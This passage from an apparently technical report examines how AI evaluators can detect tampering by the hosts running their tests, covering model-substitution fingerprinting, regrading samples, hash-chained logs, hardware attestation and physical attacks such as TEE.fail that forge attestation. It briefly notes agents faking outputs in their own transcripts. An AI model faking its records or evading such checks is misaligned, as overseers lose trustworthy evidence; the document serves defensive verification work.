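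The same sum is easier to follow with 1,000 evaluations. The host tampers with 20 of them, and the check flags 16 of those. It also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 that the host left alone. Of the 65 flagged evaluations, only 16 were tampered with, or about 25%. Of the 935 that pass the check, 4 were tampered with, or about 0.4%.

An evaluator who publicly accused the host after one alarm would therefore be wrong three times out of four. But a 25% chance of being right is too high to ignore, so the evaluator should investigate before publishing the score. If a second, equally accurate check also raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 84%, as long as the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. If a slow endpoint could set off both, the second alarm raises the probability much less.

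The starting probability matters a great deal. If the evaluator has good reason to start at 10%, perhaps because the host has a large stake in the developer and has asked about the test, an alarm raises the probability to 64% and a clean result lowers it only to about 2.3%. Evidence of motive and knowledge is therefore useful for setting the starting probability, even though it can't prove that anyone acted.

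A clean result is weak evidence if the check misses most tampering. If the check catches just 10% of tampering, a clean result lowers the probability of tampering from 2% to 1.9%, which is hardly worth the effort. A good check can become uninformative too if the host recognizes it and behaves differently while it runs, as Volkswagen's software did during official emissions tests.

### Whether a host's incentives are enough

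A cloud company has strong reasons to leave its customers' work alone. Banks and hospitals rent its machines on the understanding that it won't interfere, and many might leave if they learned it had altered even one evaluation. If being caught would cost the company $10 billion, even a 1% chance of being caught is an expected loss of $100 million. That is probably more than it could gain from altering one score, unless it owned a large share of the developer and the score could delay an important release.

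This restraint is weaker for a developer that hosts a test of its own model. The developer has more to gain from the result, and fewer of its customers would see interference as a threat to their own data. Weighing the company's gains against its losses also treats it as one decision-maker. An employee who wants a product launch to go ahead may get credit for a good result, while the company suffers most of the harm from a scandal.

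Volkswagen had a valuable reputation and millions of customers to lose, but the people responsible still cheated on emissions tests, perhaps because they did not expect anyone to find out. The company's US settlements and penalties eventually came to about $20 billion. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen's business depended on its reputation for honest audits, yet it overlooked signs of fraud.

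A contract can forbid a host from reading or altering an evaluation and can entitle the evaluator to compensation if the host does. But to claim it, the evaluator has to show that the host broke the contract, and the host often holds the logs that would prove it. Contracts and reputation work much better when someone can detect a breach, so they complement technical checks but can't replace them.

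It is better not to make safeguards depend on whether a host seems trustworthy, because outsiders can't easily observe a host's motives, and a purchase like those of 2026 can change them in the middle of an evaluator's contract. A safeguard that catches deliberate changes will often catch accidents too, which are probably more common. Safeguards can also protect an honest host, because when a result is surprising, the host can prove what its machines did instead of relying on its reputation.

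An evaluator with one week of access can't repeat every run on a second company's machines, and treating every host as hostile would leave it less time to test the model. It therefore makes sense to choose safeguards based on what the host could do, and to decide how much time to spend on them based on its motives. If the cloud provider has no ties to the developer, repeating a small random sample of runs elsewhere may be enough. If the developer hosts the test and a bad result would delay the model's release, the evaluator should repeat more runs and report which results it could not check.

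## Checks an evaluator can make without trusting the host

An evaluator can repeat a test on unconnected machines, insert tasks whose results it already knows, compare the model's answers with a reference, and keep its own log. Each of these checks covers only some of the points where a host could interfere.

### Repeating the test on another host

The evaluator copies the sandbox, tasks, grading code and limits to a cloud company with no ties to the original host or the developer. It then runs the same tasks with the same model on both hosts and compares the scores. Before starting, it should decide how small a gap it needs to detect, because this determines the number of runs. If the true scores are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of runs needed on each host is approximately:

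*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the hosts are equally good (the two-sided significance level), and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (the power).

An evaluator comparing pass rates on two hosts needs about 1,530 independent runs on each to tell 60% from 55%, but only about 95 to tell 60% from 40%. On a 200-task test, the evaluator would have to run every task about eight times on each host to have a good chance of noticing a 5-point gap. Even then, ordinary limits on time or memory could explain the gap.

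Comparing the hosts task by task reduces the number of runs needed, because hard tasks then lower both scores equally. Suppose that on one host the model solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, and that on the other host its success rate is 5 percentage points lower on every task. The evaluator would need about 965 runs on each host to detect this difference, instead of 1,530. The evaluator should also alternate between the hosts, so that a slow hour at the model's endpoint affects both.

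Rerunning an evaluation on a second host changes only the machines that run the sandbox and harness. If the model is private, both sets of runs still send requests to the developer's endpoint, so a substituted model there would change both scores equally.

### Rechecking a sample of results

An evaluator that suspects altered results, as opposed to slow machines, can often use a much smaller sample. It saves the files the model produced and grades a random selection again on its own computer. If the host altered a fraction *f* of the results, the chance that *k* rechecks catch at least one alteration is:

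1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a host has altered 5% of the results, an evaluator who rechecks 59 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered result. If the host has altered only 1%, the evaluator needs 299 rechecks for the same chance. A host has to alter at least 5% of the results to move a score by 5 points, so 59 rechecks are usually enough to catch a change of that size.

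The formula assumes that rechecking an altered result always exposes the alteration. This is reasonable for regrading, because a grading script should give the same result for the same files. It is a poor assumption for rerunning the model, since a model that solves a task 60% of the time will often fail on the second attempt without any interference. If each recheck of an altered result had only a 50% chance of exposing the alteration, the evaluator would need 119 rechecks instead of 59. Regrading can't expose changes the host made to the files before the evaluator saved them.

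When a conclusion depends on a single result, rechecking a sample saves little work over rechecking everything. If an evaluator makes 500 attempts to get past a model's safeguards and the host hides the only success, the evaluator has to recheck 475 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

### Inserting tasks with known results

An evaluator can test the sandbox and grader by running a script in place of the model. The script submits a correct solution, which should pass, and a wrong one, which should fail. It can also run a program that needs a known amount of memory and a calculation the evaluator has already timed on its own machine. There is little random variation without a model, so an unexpected result points to a problem with the sandbox, the clock or the grader. Submitting a wrong solution would probably have exposed the broken grader in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The evaluator should spread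 these tasks through the test, because the host's machines may be slower at some hours, and should time them with a clock outside the host.

To check the endpoint, the evaluator needs questions on which it already knows the genuine model's score. Comparing scores can reveal large changes. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, *Real Money, Fake Models* reports a score of 83.82% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Google's official endpoint and about 37% on three unofficial services. An identity test still identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three. The researchers suspect that the services ran the genuine model but turned off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money, a change that an identity test could easily miss.

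Some test questions are better than others at revealing a swapped model. One service claimed to offer GPT-4o mini, but its replies looked more like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.93% on GPQA, a test of science questions, compared with 44.61% for the official GPT-4o mini. An evaluator who used only GPQA would probably have missed the swap. On AIME 2025, a harder mathematics test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and the official GPT-4o mini scored 14.44%.

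Known results are much less useful for detecting compression. Cai and colleagues compared five models with their 8-bit versions on four standard tests and found that the scores were generally close. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. By the formula for comparing hosts, an evaluator would need about 250,000 independent answers from each version to tell those scores apart. On GPQA, the 8-bit version scored higher than the original. If a provider doesn't disclose its temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, it could also blame a low score on that setting.

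### Comparing the model's answers with a reference

A reference signature records how a model usually answers certain prompts. The evaluator collects it from a trusted copy of the model, then sends the same prompts to the suspect endpoint and looks for differences.

Cai and colleagues found that the simplest checks fail. Asking a model for its name reveals its family at best, and a hidden instruction can make it give another name. Earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart by their writing style, but the classifiers Cai and colleagues trained were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, at telling a model from its 8-bit version. Exact matching seems too strict. With randomness switched off, the replies from commercial services never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies across 100 prompts, probably because of harmless differences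 in hardware and software.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) proposed a statistical comparison instead. The evaluator collects many replies from both endpoints, measures whether replies from the same endpoint resemble each other more than replies from different endpoints, and then shuffles the replies between the two groups many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. In Cai and colleagues' tests on smaller models, this method detected 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but if only 20% of the replies came from the compressed version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

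More recent methods choose prompts on which models are likely to differ. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask the trusted model for obscure facts with numerical answers and keep the questions it answers consistently, even if the answer is wrong. A repeated mistake is useful because another model is unlikely to make the same one. They then measure how often the trusted model disagrees with its own stored answers and flag an endpoint that disagrees significantly more often. For Claude Opus 4.6, they kept 681 questions, and the model disagreed with its stored answers 4.3% of the time. One reseller's endpoint disagreed 19.7% of the time and failed the test, while another's disagreed 4.3% of the time and passed.

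The method detected all 155 cases in which Fang and colleagues replaced a model with a cheaper or similarly priced one, and it gave no false alarms in 16 honest trials. Sixteen trials are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate, since a method that wrongly flags 17% of honest trials would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 16. A later round of 28 honest trials also produced no false alarms.

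Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use even simpler questions. They ask a model to pick from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours, because models tend to differ in which options they pick most often. In each audit, they ask five questions 50 times and compare the choices with 1,000 stored answers per question. They test each question separately, then combine the results so that a strong difference on one question can outweigh weak evidence from the others.

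In a closer study of four models, these 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents and led to the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. That average covers 15 substitutes for every honest endpoint, so it is a poor measure of false alarms, which the researchers' threshold should limit to about 5%.

### Why published error rates may not apply

An endpoint can fail a signature test even if it runs the right model. When Miao and colleagues made moderate changes to the instructions or settings of the genuine DeepSeek model, such as requiring answers in a particular data format, their test rejected it in at least 99% of audits. A failed test therefore shows that the endpoint behaves differently from the reference, but not why.

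Fang and colleagues compared five methods under conditions like these. They used five models and varied the instructions, the temperature and whether the prompt included retrieved documents.

| Method | What it compares | False alarms in 30 honest trials | Substitutions detected out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | Answers to obscure factual questions | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | Biases in supposedly random choices | 6 | 48 |
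| LLMmap | Replies to a fixed set of questions | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | Changes in replies after small changes to the prompt | 23 | 45 |
| Model equality testing | Overall distribution of replies | 29 | 60 |

Fang and colleagues designed the winning method and adapted the rival methods for the comparison, so an independent repeat would be useful. *Real Money, Fake Models* got far better results from two of the rivals on three honest endpoints and three with substitutes that were set up for the test. LLMmap had a 3% false-alarm rate and missed 5% of substitutions, while model equality testing had rates of about 5% and 19%. The difference between the two papers' results probably comes largely from the altered instructions and settings. An evaluator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on a trusted endpoint with its own settings before accusing anyone.

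Mixing models also makes detection harder for the newer methods. In simulations, Fang and colleagues needed two rounds of questions to detect 95% of cases in which a cheap substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. For a substitute of a similar class to the original, the substitute's share was 22% to 55%. A provider that diverted 10% of requests might well escape detection, even though the substitution would affect most long agent tasks.

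These methods work best for checking resellers, because the evaluator can use the developer's official endpoint as the reference. An evaluator that doubts the developer itself has no independent reference for a private model. It can still compare results from its own account with those from an account it opens under another name, to see whether the developer treats evaluators differently. It can also record a model's signature before release and compare it with the released product's, though new instructions or settings may cause a false alarm.

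Some endpoints report the probability that the model gave each token (a word or part of a word), so an evaluator can compare an endpoint's current probabilities with earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used this method to detect one change to Grok 4 on xAI's endpoint between July and October 2025 and one to GPT-4o on Azure between June and December. An evaluator could take the same measurements before, during and after a test to check whether the model stayed the same. The measurements would not show whether the endpoint was serving the right model at the start. Not every provider reports the probabilities either. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic and AWS's Bedrock service did not report them in March 2025.

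### Replaying the answers on a trusted copy

If a model's weights are public, the evaluator can use them to check the replies it received during the test, without asking any special questions. Running the prompts again may not produce the same text, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together, and one different token can change the rest of a reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness switched off and gave 80 different replies.

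Their solution compares the replies one token at a time. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise, scaled by the temperature, and chooses the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random number generator that starts from a number called a seed, so two computers with the same seed and the same method add the same noise. The evaluator feeds the provider's reply through its own copy of the model and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. The difference at that position is:

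*d* = (*s*<sub>v</sub> + *T* *g*<sub>v</sub>) − (*s*<sub>c</sub> + *T* *g*<sub>c</sub>)

Here *s* is the model's score for a token, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature. The letter *v* marks the token that the evaluator's copy of the model would choose, and *c* marks the one in the provider's reply. If the two tokens are the same, *d* is zero. The evaluator caps extreme values of *d*, averages *d* over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest machines.

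More than 98% of tokens normally match. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from the original with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Subtler changes, such as storing only the model's intermediate results at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Long agent tests usually produce more tokens than that.

Hardware differences can hide small changes. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for several types of chip, their standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.0 from 1.1 for one of the three models they tested. When the provider and evaluator used the same setup, the score could distinguish them after a few thousand tokens.

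The provider also has to let the evaluator set the seed and disclose how its software uses it. The seed doesn't matter at a temperature of zero, where there is no sampling noise, but a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for those requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs no shared seed. It compares the endpoint's replies with many from a local copy of the model, typically 100 per prompt. According to Karvonen and colleagues, that test does not reliably detect 8-bit compression.

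A provider can speed up the replay method by also sending compressed records of the model's internal calculations. An evaluator then needs only two tokens of text to detect that the model has been compressed to 4 bits. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that such records show only that a text is consistent with the model. A dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the genuine model and send the matching records.

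For private models, a provider could in principle prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that it ran the right calculation, but this is still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove a single 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, plus about 23 days of preparation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes demanding proofs for only a few random requests that look like ordinary ones. It argues that a provider saves money only by cheating on many requests, so a small sample will probably catch it. This works well against cost-cutting, but a host that wanted to change one important test result might need to alter only a few replies, which a small sample could miss.

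### Keeping a log that the host can't secretly edit

The evaluator can run the harness on a machine it owns and save every prompt, reply, command, output and error there as it arrives, timestamped by that machine's clock. The log should start with a list of all planned runs, so that readers can see if any are missing.

If the log has to stay on the host's disks, a hash chain makes later edits detectable. A cryptographic hash function, *H*, turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different value, and there is no known practical way to find other data that gives the same value. For each new record, the harness calculates:

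*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> || record<sub>*i*</sub>)

The symbol || means that the harness joins the previous value to the new record before applying *H*. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose a log has 1,000 records and someone relabels record 40 from a wrong answer to an infrastructure failure. This changes *h*<sub>40</sub> and every value after it. The host could recalculate them to make the log consistent again, so the evaluator has to keep copies of the latest value elsewhere, for example on its own office computer and with another organization. If the value recalculated from the stored log doesn't match the copy, someone has edited the log. The copies don't reveal the records, so the evaluator can give one to the developer without disclosing its test questions.

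Records are protected only after a copy leaves the host. If the harness sends a copy every ten minutes, the host could still rewrite up to ten minutes of records before the next one is sent.

A hash chain also can't reveal that a record was false when the harness wrote it. If the host replaces a command's output before the harness receives it, the chain preserves the false output. A host that also runs the harness could change a record in memory before the harness calculates its hash. In the Hugging Face incident, agents faked some of the outputs in their own transcripts, and a hash chain would have preserved those too.

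### If the host recognizes the check

A host can pass many checks by behaving well only while they run. Miao and colleagues ask the same five questions 50 times each, which a host could easily spot, and they leave this problem to future work. Fang and colleagues can generate new questions for each audit and reword them to look like ordinary requests, but they don't claim their method is secure against a provider that recognizes the audit questions perfectly. A group of trivia questions would also look out of place during a coding test.

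Checking work the host has already done is safer. The evaluator can save all the replies and files, then randomly choose which to regrade or replay. The host has to decide whether to interfere before anyone knows which results the evaluator will check, so recognizing the evaluator doesn't help the host avoid detection.

But replaying replies requires the model's weights, so with a private model, the evaluator can regrade the work but can't confirm which model did it. Comparing the evaluator's account with ordinary customers' accounts would expose special treatment of evaluators, but a developer that substituted the same model for every customer would pass that comparison. To detect this, the evaluator would need evidence from the developer's own machines, such as hardware proof of which model they had loaded.

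## Hardware attestation and confidential computing

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts memory with keys that the host's software can't read, and it signs a statement of which software it has loaded there. If the TEE works, an administrator who searches the memory finds only encrypted data, and the evaluator can check the signed statement remotely before sending any test materials. Engineers call this confidential computing.

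### From start-up to the release of secrets

To run its test harness on a machine it doesn't control, an evaluator first builds the software image, the complete set of files the machine will load, and calculates the image's hash, which is the expected value. The image contains no secrets, because the host has to handle it.

The host then starts the image in a TEE. During start-up, the hardware measures the software by hashing its parts as they load and storing the results where the host can't change them. The software creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data, and a matching private key, which never leaves the TEE.

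Next, the evaluator sends a random number and gets back a signed report containing the measurement, the random number and the public key. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for this report. The signature must be valid under the processor maker's certificates, the measurement must match the expected value, and the random number must be the one the evaluator just sent. Checking the random number stops a host from reusing an old report made when the machine was set up correctly.

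The evaluator waits until these checks pass before it encrypts its questions and answer key with the public key and sends them. The host can forward the encrypted files but can't open them. If the host had changed even one line of the harness, the measurement would not match and the evaluator would not send its questions.

Attesting a large model requires a second set of evidence, because the model runs on graphics processors (GPUs) as well as the main processor. A common setup combines Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, with Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects the GPU. In a combined check, Intel's verification service examines the evidence about the virtual machine and forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's service.

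### Who the evaluator still has to trust

Attestation removes the need to trust the host's administrators, but the evaluator must still trust several other parties. The most important is the processor's maker, which designed the isolation and controls the keys that every attestation signature depends on. It could therefore certify a machine that has no protection.

For GPUs, much of this trust rests on one company, Nvidia, which makes the chips, runs the service that checks their reports, and runs another that supplies the reference values for the check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the GPU system, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Nvidia also reportedly backs both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has a stake in tests of their models. But it doesn't normally run the evaluator's machine, so it would probably need the host's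 help to interfere with a particular test.

The evaluator also has to trust whoever wrote and approved the software image, unless it can read the code and rebuild the image itself. And it has to trust whoever can physically open the server, usually the host.

Confidential computing helps most when the host and the processor's maker are separate companies with no shared interest in the evaluation's result. By comparison, AWS's limits on its own staff depend on AWS's own design and updates.

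### The Attestable Audits protocols

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the University of Cambridge, applies these ideas to AI evaluations. It starts from the mutual privacy problem with an untrusted host added. The developer won't share its model's weights, the evaluator shares its test only with a regulator, and the machines belong to a third party that neither side trusts.

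The design has three protocols. In each, the trusted execution environment (TEE) starts from a published image and creates its keys, and the other parties check its attestation report before they send anything.

The optional preparation protocol lets a developer compress a model that is too large for the TEE used in the audit. The developer encrypts the full model, *M*, and sends it to a TEE, which decrypts it, produces a smaller version, *M*<sub>q</sub>, and returns that version encrypted. The TEE also signs the hashes of both models so others can confirm that *M*<sub>q</sub> came from *M*.

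In the audit protocol, the developer sends the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends the encrypted audit code, *C*, and test data, *D*. The TEE runs the code in a sandbox so that neither the audit code nor the model's code can tamper with the rest of the system. The code produces a single overall result, *R*. Releasing only this result protects the developer, because a dishonest evaluator could hide very little of the model's weights in it.

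The inference protocol covers use of the model after the audit. A new TEE downloads the audit's signed statements, loads the developer's model and shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. A user can then send an encrypted prompt and receive the reply with a signed statement linking it to the audited model. Each user session runs in a fresh virtual machine, so no prompts remain from earlier sessions.

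According to the paper's text, the signed statements connect the following items, where *H* is a hash function and || joins two pieces of data:

- Preparation: *H*(*M*) and *H*(*M*<sub>q</sub>)
- Audit: *H*(*M*<sub>q</sub>), *H*(*C* || *D*) and *R*
- Inference: *H*(*M*), *p*, *x* and *R*

The preparation and audit statements go into a public log along with the result. The system's developers also publish the software image and its build scripts, so anyone can reconstruct the environment. The weights, questions and grading code stay private. The inference statement goes only to the user, who can later show it to a regulator as proof that an audited model gave a harmful reply.

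The protocols can show whether the public gets the same model that the evaluator tested, which an evaluator can't determine by studying a private model's replies. In the paper's pseudocode, the signed audit statement contains the hashes of the model and the audit but not the result, which the TEE publishes separately. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, someone who controlled the network could replace the score without invalidating the signature. Adding the result to the signed data, as the text describes, would fix this. Schnabl and colleagues also leave out protection against replayed messages, which they say a real system would need.

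The preparation protocol proves where the compressed model came from but not that it behaves like the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could release the full model and use an audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation, but this depends on the two models behaving similarly, which a hash can't show.

Signing one overall result also makes it hard for outsiders to check individual answers. Bicakci proposes a more detailed record for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. For each application, a TEE would sign a record containing a hash of the original file, a hash of the cleaned-up text the model read, the versions of the model and scoring rules, the time and the output. An evaluator could keep a similar record for each task. If a host claimed that a run had failed because of the infrastructure, the record would show whether the TEE had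 produced a result.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments on AWS cloud machines. They ran a compressed 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU for general knowledge, XSum for summarizing, and ToxicChat for toxic replies. They then repeated the tests on ordinary machines and on a GPU, which ran the model at 16 bits.

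| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary machine with 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary machine with 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its table implies about 48 times ($5.80 against $0.12). The lower figure matches the cost of an ordinary four-core machine relative to the GPU. The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as that machine, mainly because the researchers had to rent a larger machine and could give only part of it to the enclave. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower.

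Most of the slowdown therefore came from running a language model without a GPU. An agent that wrote 100,000 tokens would need about 15 hours in the enclave, compared with about 8 minutes on the GPU. The enclave's speed is tolerable for a short multiple-choice test but not for a long agent test.

The compressed model also scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version. Formatting caused some of this gap, since the enclave's score rises to 57.4% if we exclude replies the grader couldn't parse. A developer who audited the compressed model and released the full one would still be publishing a score for a model that behaves somewhat differently from the released one.

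The prototype's other weakness is that AWS ran the machines, designed the enclaves and controlled the keys that signed the reports. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone involved has to trust the hardware vendor, here AWS. The prototype can protect the developer and the evaluator from each other, but it offers no independent evidence that AWS behaved honestly. If AWS's parent company had a stake in the model being tested, the evaluator would have gained little independence from AWS.

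### Using hardware from several makers

To avoid depending on a single hardware maker, auditors could run the same audit separately on hardware from different makers. Readers could then rely on whichever maker they trusted, and comparing the results could expose a false one. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this strengthens the evidence for the result but weakens secrecy, because every system holds a copy of the model and the test, and one compromised system is enough to leak both.

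Suppose each maker's system has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the others. With two systems, the chance that both are broken, which could let an attacker falsify both results, is 0.25%. The chance that at least one is broken, which could let the secrets leak, is 9.75%. With three systems, the chance that all are broken falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is broken rises to about 14%.

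The independence assumption is optimistic, since one flaw can affect several makers' hardware. The same model can also give slightly different replies on different hardware, so the evaluator would have to decide in advance how large a difference in scores to accept. It might make sense to run the public part of a test on several makers' hardware and the secret part on only one maker's.

### Confidential GPUs in 2026

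Schnabl and colleagues expected that running their system on GPUs with confidential computing would cost at best about five times as much as ordinary inference. More recent cost measurements are much lower, but they come from ordinary use of models rather than audits.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with confidential computing switched on and off, on one server with an Intel processor and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. With well-configured software, switching it on slowed a model with 229 billion parameters by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With unadapted standard software, the slowdown was 30 to 40%.

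Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found losses of 13 to 27% on Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs. The two papers largely agree about the cause. Yin and Wang found that the GPU itself calculated at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from passing data and commands between the protected virtual machine and the GPU, because each crossing requires encryption and adds a fixed delay. Software that makes many small crossings slows down the most.

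Asad and Grunseid demonstrated this with a small program that imitates a language model writing text. When the program sent its roughly 181 commands per step one at a time, confidential computing made each step take 2.41 times as long. When it recorded the commands once and sent them as a single package, each step took 1.04 times as long. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single scheduling setting.

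Both papers come from companies that sell confidential computing (Confidential.ai and Phala), so independent replication would be valuable. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker, and they left out attestation and start-up time. Most of Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs.

Even a moderate slowdown can affect a score. If a model normally spends 45 minutes writing text in a task with a one-hour limit, a 30% loss of speed would stretch this to about 64 minutes and turn a success into a timeout. An evaluator should therefore either adjust the time limits or compare the result only with others from the same protected setup.

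Model size is also less of an obstacle than it was. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 did not support several GPUs at once, which ruled out the largest models. The H100's generation, Hopper, also has a mode that gives one customer a whole group of GPUs, but according to a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, it doesn't encrypt the traffic between them. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, encrypts that traffic, according to Asad and Grunseid.

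On B300 servers, customers can rent protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The host runs the software that connects the GPUs and directs traffic between them, but Yin and Wang found that the attestation report customers receive doesn't cover that software or its routing tables. Encryption should limit what a host could learn by misdirecting the traffic, but an evaluator can't use the report to confirm that the GPUs are connected correctly.

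OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, used TEEs for an evaluation in 2023, although Schnabl and colleagues criticize that system as neither general nor reproducible. Commercial services may offer a quicker route. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure has a confidential inference service that runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model, software and hidden instructions it allows. Anthropic has also published a design for confidential inference.

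An evaluator that used such an endpoint for a private model would have signed evidence of what had loaded, which no set of test questions can provide. On the Azure service, Microsoft would run the machine and Intel would vouch for the signature. This division is useful for testing an OpenAI model because Microsoft is an OpenAI shareholder, although Microsoft would still house the server.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the server

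In 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs, all of which require physically attaching a device to the server. An outside criminal would find this difficult, but the data centre's owner would not. Of the systems in the table, Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of computer memory.

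| Attack | Result | Equipment cost | Systems affected | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Gained access to protected memory and could corrupt it | About $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| WireTap | Could obtain keys that sign attestation reports | Under $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Obtained signing keys and passed attestation without protection | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5; Nvidia's attestation | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

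The Hacker News (2025) described the scope of Battering RAM, and the news aggregator Particle News reported the costs of Battering RAM and WireTap. SecurityWeek reported that software or firmware updates can't fix Battering RAM.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious of the three for evaluators. The researchers extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated fully trusted and up to date. With such a key, they could sign false reports for any processor. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed the check while running work without protection. One program they defeated this way was a front end for a language model.

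A dishonest host could extract a key from one machine in private and use it to make unprotected machines look protected, without attacking the server an evaluator was using. The evaluator would see a valid signature and the expected measurement, and would send its answer key to a machine that the host could read. Researchers have demonstrated these attacks, but their demonstrations aren't evidence that a cloud company has done this to a customer.

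Intel and AMD don't dispute the results but say they never promised protection against this kind of attacker. Intel said it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned fix.

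In a technical paper, Intel (2026) claims that its protections against software attacks keep data secret, stop the host from changing it unnoticed (integrity protection) and stop the host from putting back old data (replay protection). Against physical attacks, Intel claims only partial secrecy and no replay protection. It claims no integrity protection against physical attacks in its standard mode and partial protection in a stronger mode that some newer processors offer.

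Schnabl and colleagues, who name Intel and AMD systems as alternatives to AWS's, wrote that memory encryption would keep physical attackers from accessing data in use. Attacks later in 2025 showed that it doesn't on those Intel and AMD systems.

Processor makers advise customers to use machines in physically secure places. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now let users verify that a processor is in a known cloud company's data centre, or accept only particular processors from a list. Intel suggests that platform owners identify their machines through the certificates they hold. These checks protect well against an unknown person who rents out a modified server from home. They are much less useful to an evaluator that doubts the cloud company, because they confirm that the company has physical control of the machine. They would be more useful to that evaluator if a neutral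 organization owned the building or if inspectors could examine the hardware.

Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reported a flaw called Fabricked that could let a malicious cloud host read AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers who claimed that a host could infer data from how a protected machine uses shared parts of the processor. Intel says careful programming inside the TEE can prevent this. Attestation reports include firmware and other software versions, so an evaluator can refuse machines with known flaws. However, TEE.fail worked on a machine whose status was up to date.

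A trusted execution environment (TEE) greatly reduces the number of people who could interfere with an evaluation. On an ordinary virtual machine, one administrator with the right permissions might be able to do it. With a TEE, the host would need to exploit an unknown flaw or find staff willing to open a server and attach equipment to it. This is a strong deterrent for a cloud company with no ties to the developer, but a weaker one for a developer that tests its model in its own data centre, because the developer has both physical access and a reason to use it.

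### Zero-knowledge proofs

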